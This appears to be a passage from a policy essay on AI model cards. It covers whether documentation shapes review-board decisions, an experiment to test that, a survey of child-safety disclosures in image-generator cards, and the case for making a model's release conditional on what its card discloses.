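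The closest evidence comes from individual companies. Microsoft's reviewers helped limit what Copilot Cowork could do, and OpenAI added safeguards before it released Astra. In both cases, the decision-makers relied on internal evidence, and the company described the decision afterwards. Axon's ethics board left a clearer record of its research, debate and vote against the pilot, but the company bypassed the board. An outsider can't trace any of these decisions to a model card.

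Cards may still affect boards without outsiders seeing it, because boards mostly meet in private and developers may fix or drop a bad proposal before the meeting.

An experiment could help settle whether documentation changes decisions. Researchers could show the same proposed product to panels of experienced reviewers and count how many panels demand changes. Half the panels would get a model card that breaks down errors by group, and the other half would get only the average. If 30% demanded changes with the average and 60% with the full card, about 40 panels in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference.

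Companies could collect evidence more easily. For each review, the board's secretary could note whether the decision changed after members read the documentation, and which result changed it. The company could publish an annual count without revealing trade secrets. It could also learn from the count which parts of its documentation reviewers use and which it could shorten.

### When release depends on what the card discloses

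Kale and colleagues argue that disclosing safety measures is effective only if a model's release depends on having them. Their subject is AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but the argument applies more widely. Filling in a section on child safety gives developers an occasion to check their safeguards, but this may achieve nothing if they can leave the section blank and release the model anyway.

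Kale and colleagues examined the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model or system card, but only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 discussed child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and three others had no card at all. The researchers stress that missing documentation does not mean a product lacks safeguards, but it does show that a product can become popular without disclosing any.

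Disclosing a model's weak safeguards in its card warns responsible companies away from it, but also helps offenders choose it. Users of the smile detector, by contrast, want it to work and would welcome a warning. A warning does not stop a user who intends harm, so the safeguards have to be in place before release.

IBM, Microsoft and Face++ improved their products even though no rule made sales depend on it. Publicity and competition were probably enough, but outsiders could test those products cheaply with a set of photographs. They can't legally test whether a model will produce abuse images, because deliberately generating them is illegal in the United States, even for a test. The case for making release conditional is much stronger when outsiders can't legally run the decisive test.

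A board can set conditions on a system's release instead of banning it. For example, OpenAI's abuse-image classifier missed far more images tagged as showing Black people than others, but withholding it might have left some platforms with no classifier. A board could have approved it on condition that human reviewers also checked some of the images it passed, until the company narrowed the gap.

Fixed fields in the documentation could help enforce such conditions, much as Microsoft relies on fixed triggers to decide which uses get a review. Winecoff and Bogen warn that this kind of automation can oversimplify risks and lead a team to apply an unsuitable remedy.

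Making release depend on the model card also gives the developer writing it a reason to describe weaknesses more gently, or to choose tests that don't reveal them. Admitting a weakness does the developer little harm if nobody acts on the card, but it could delay a launch by a month if release depends on it. It therefore becomes more important for someone other than the developer to check the card as decisions depend on it more.
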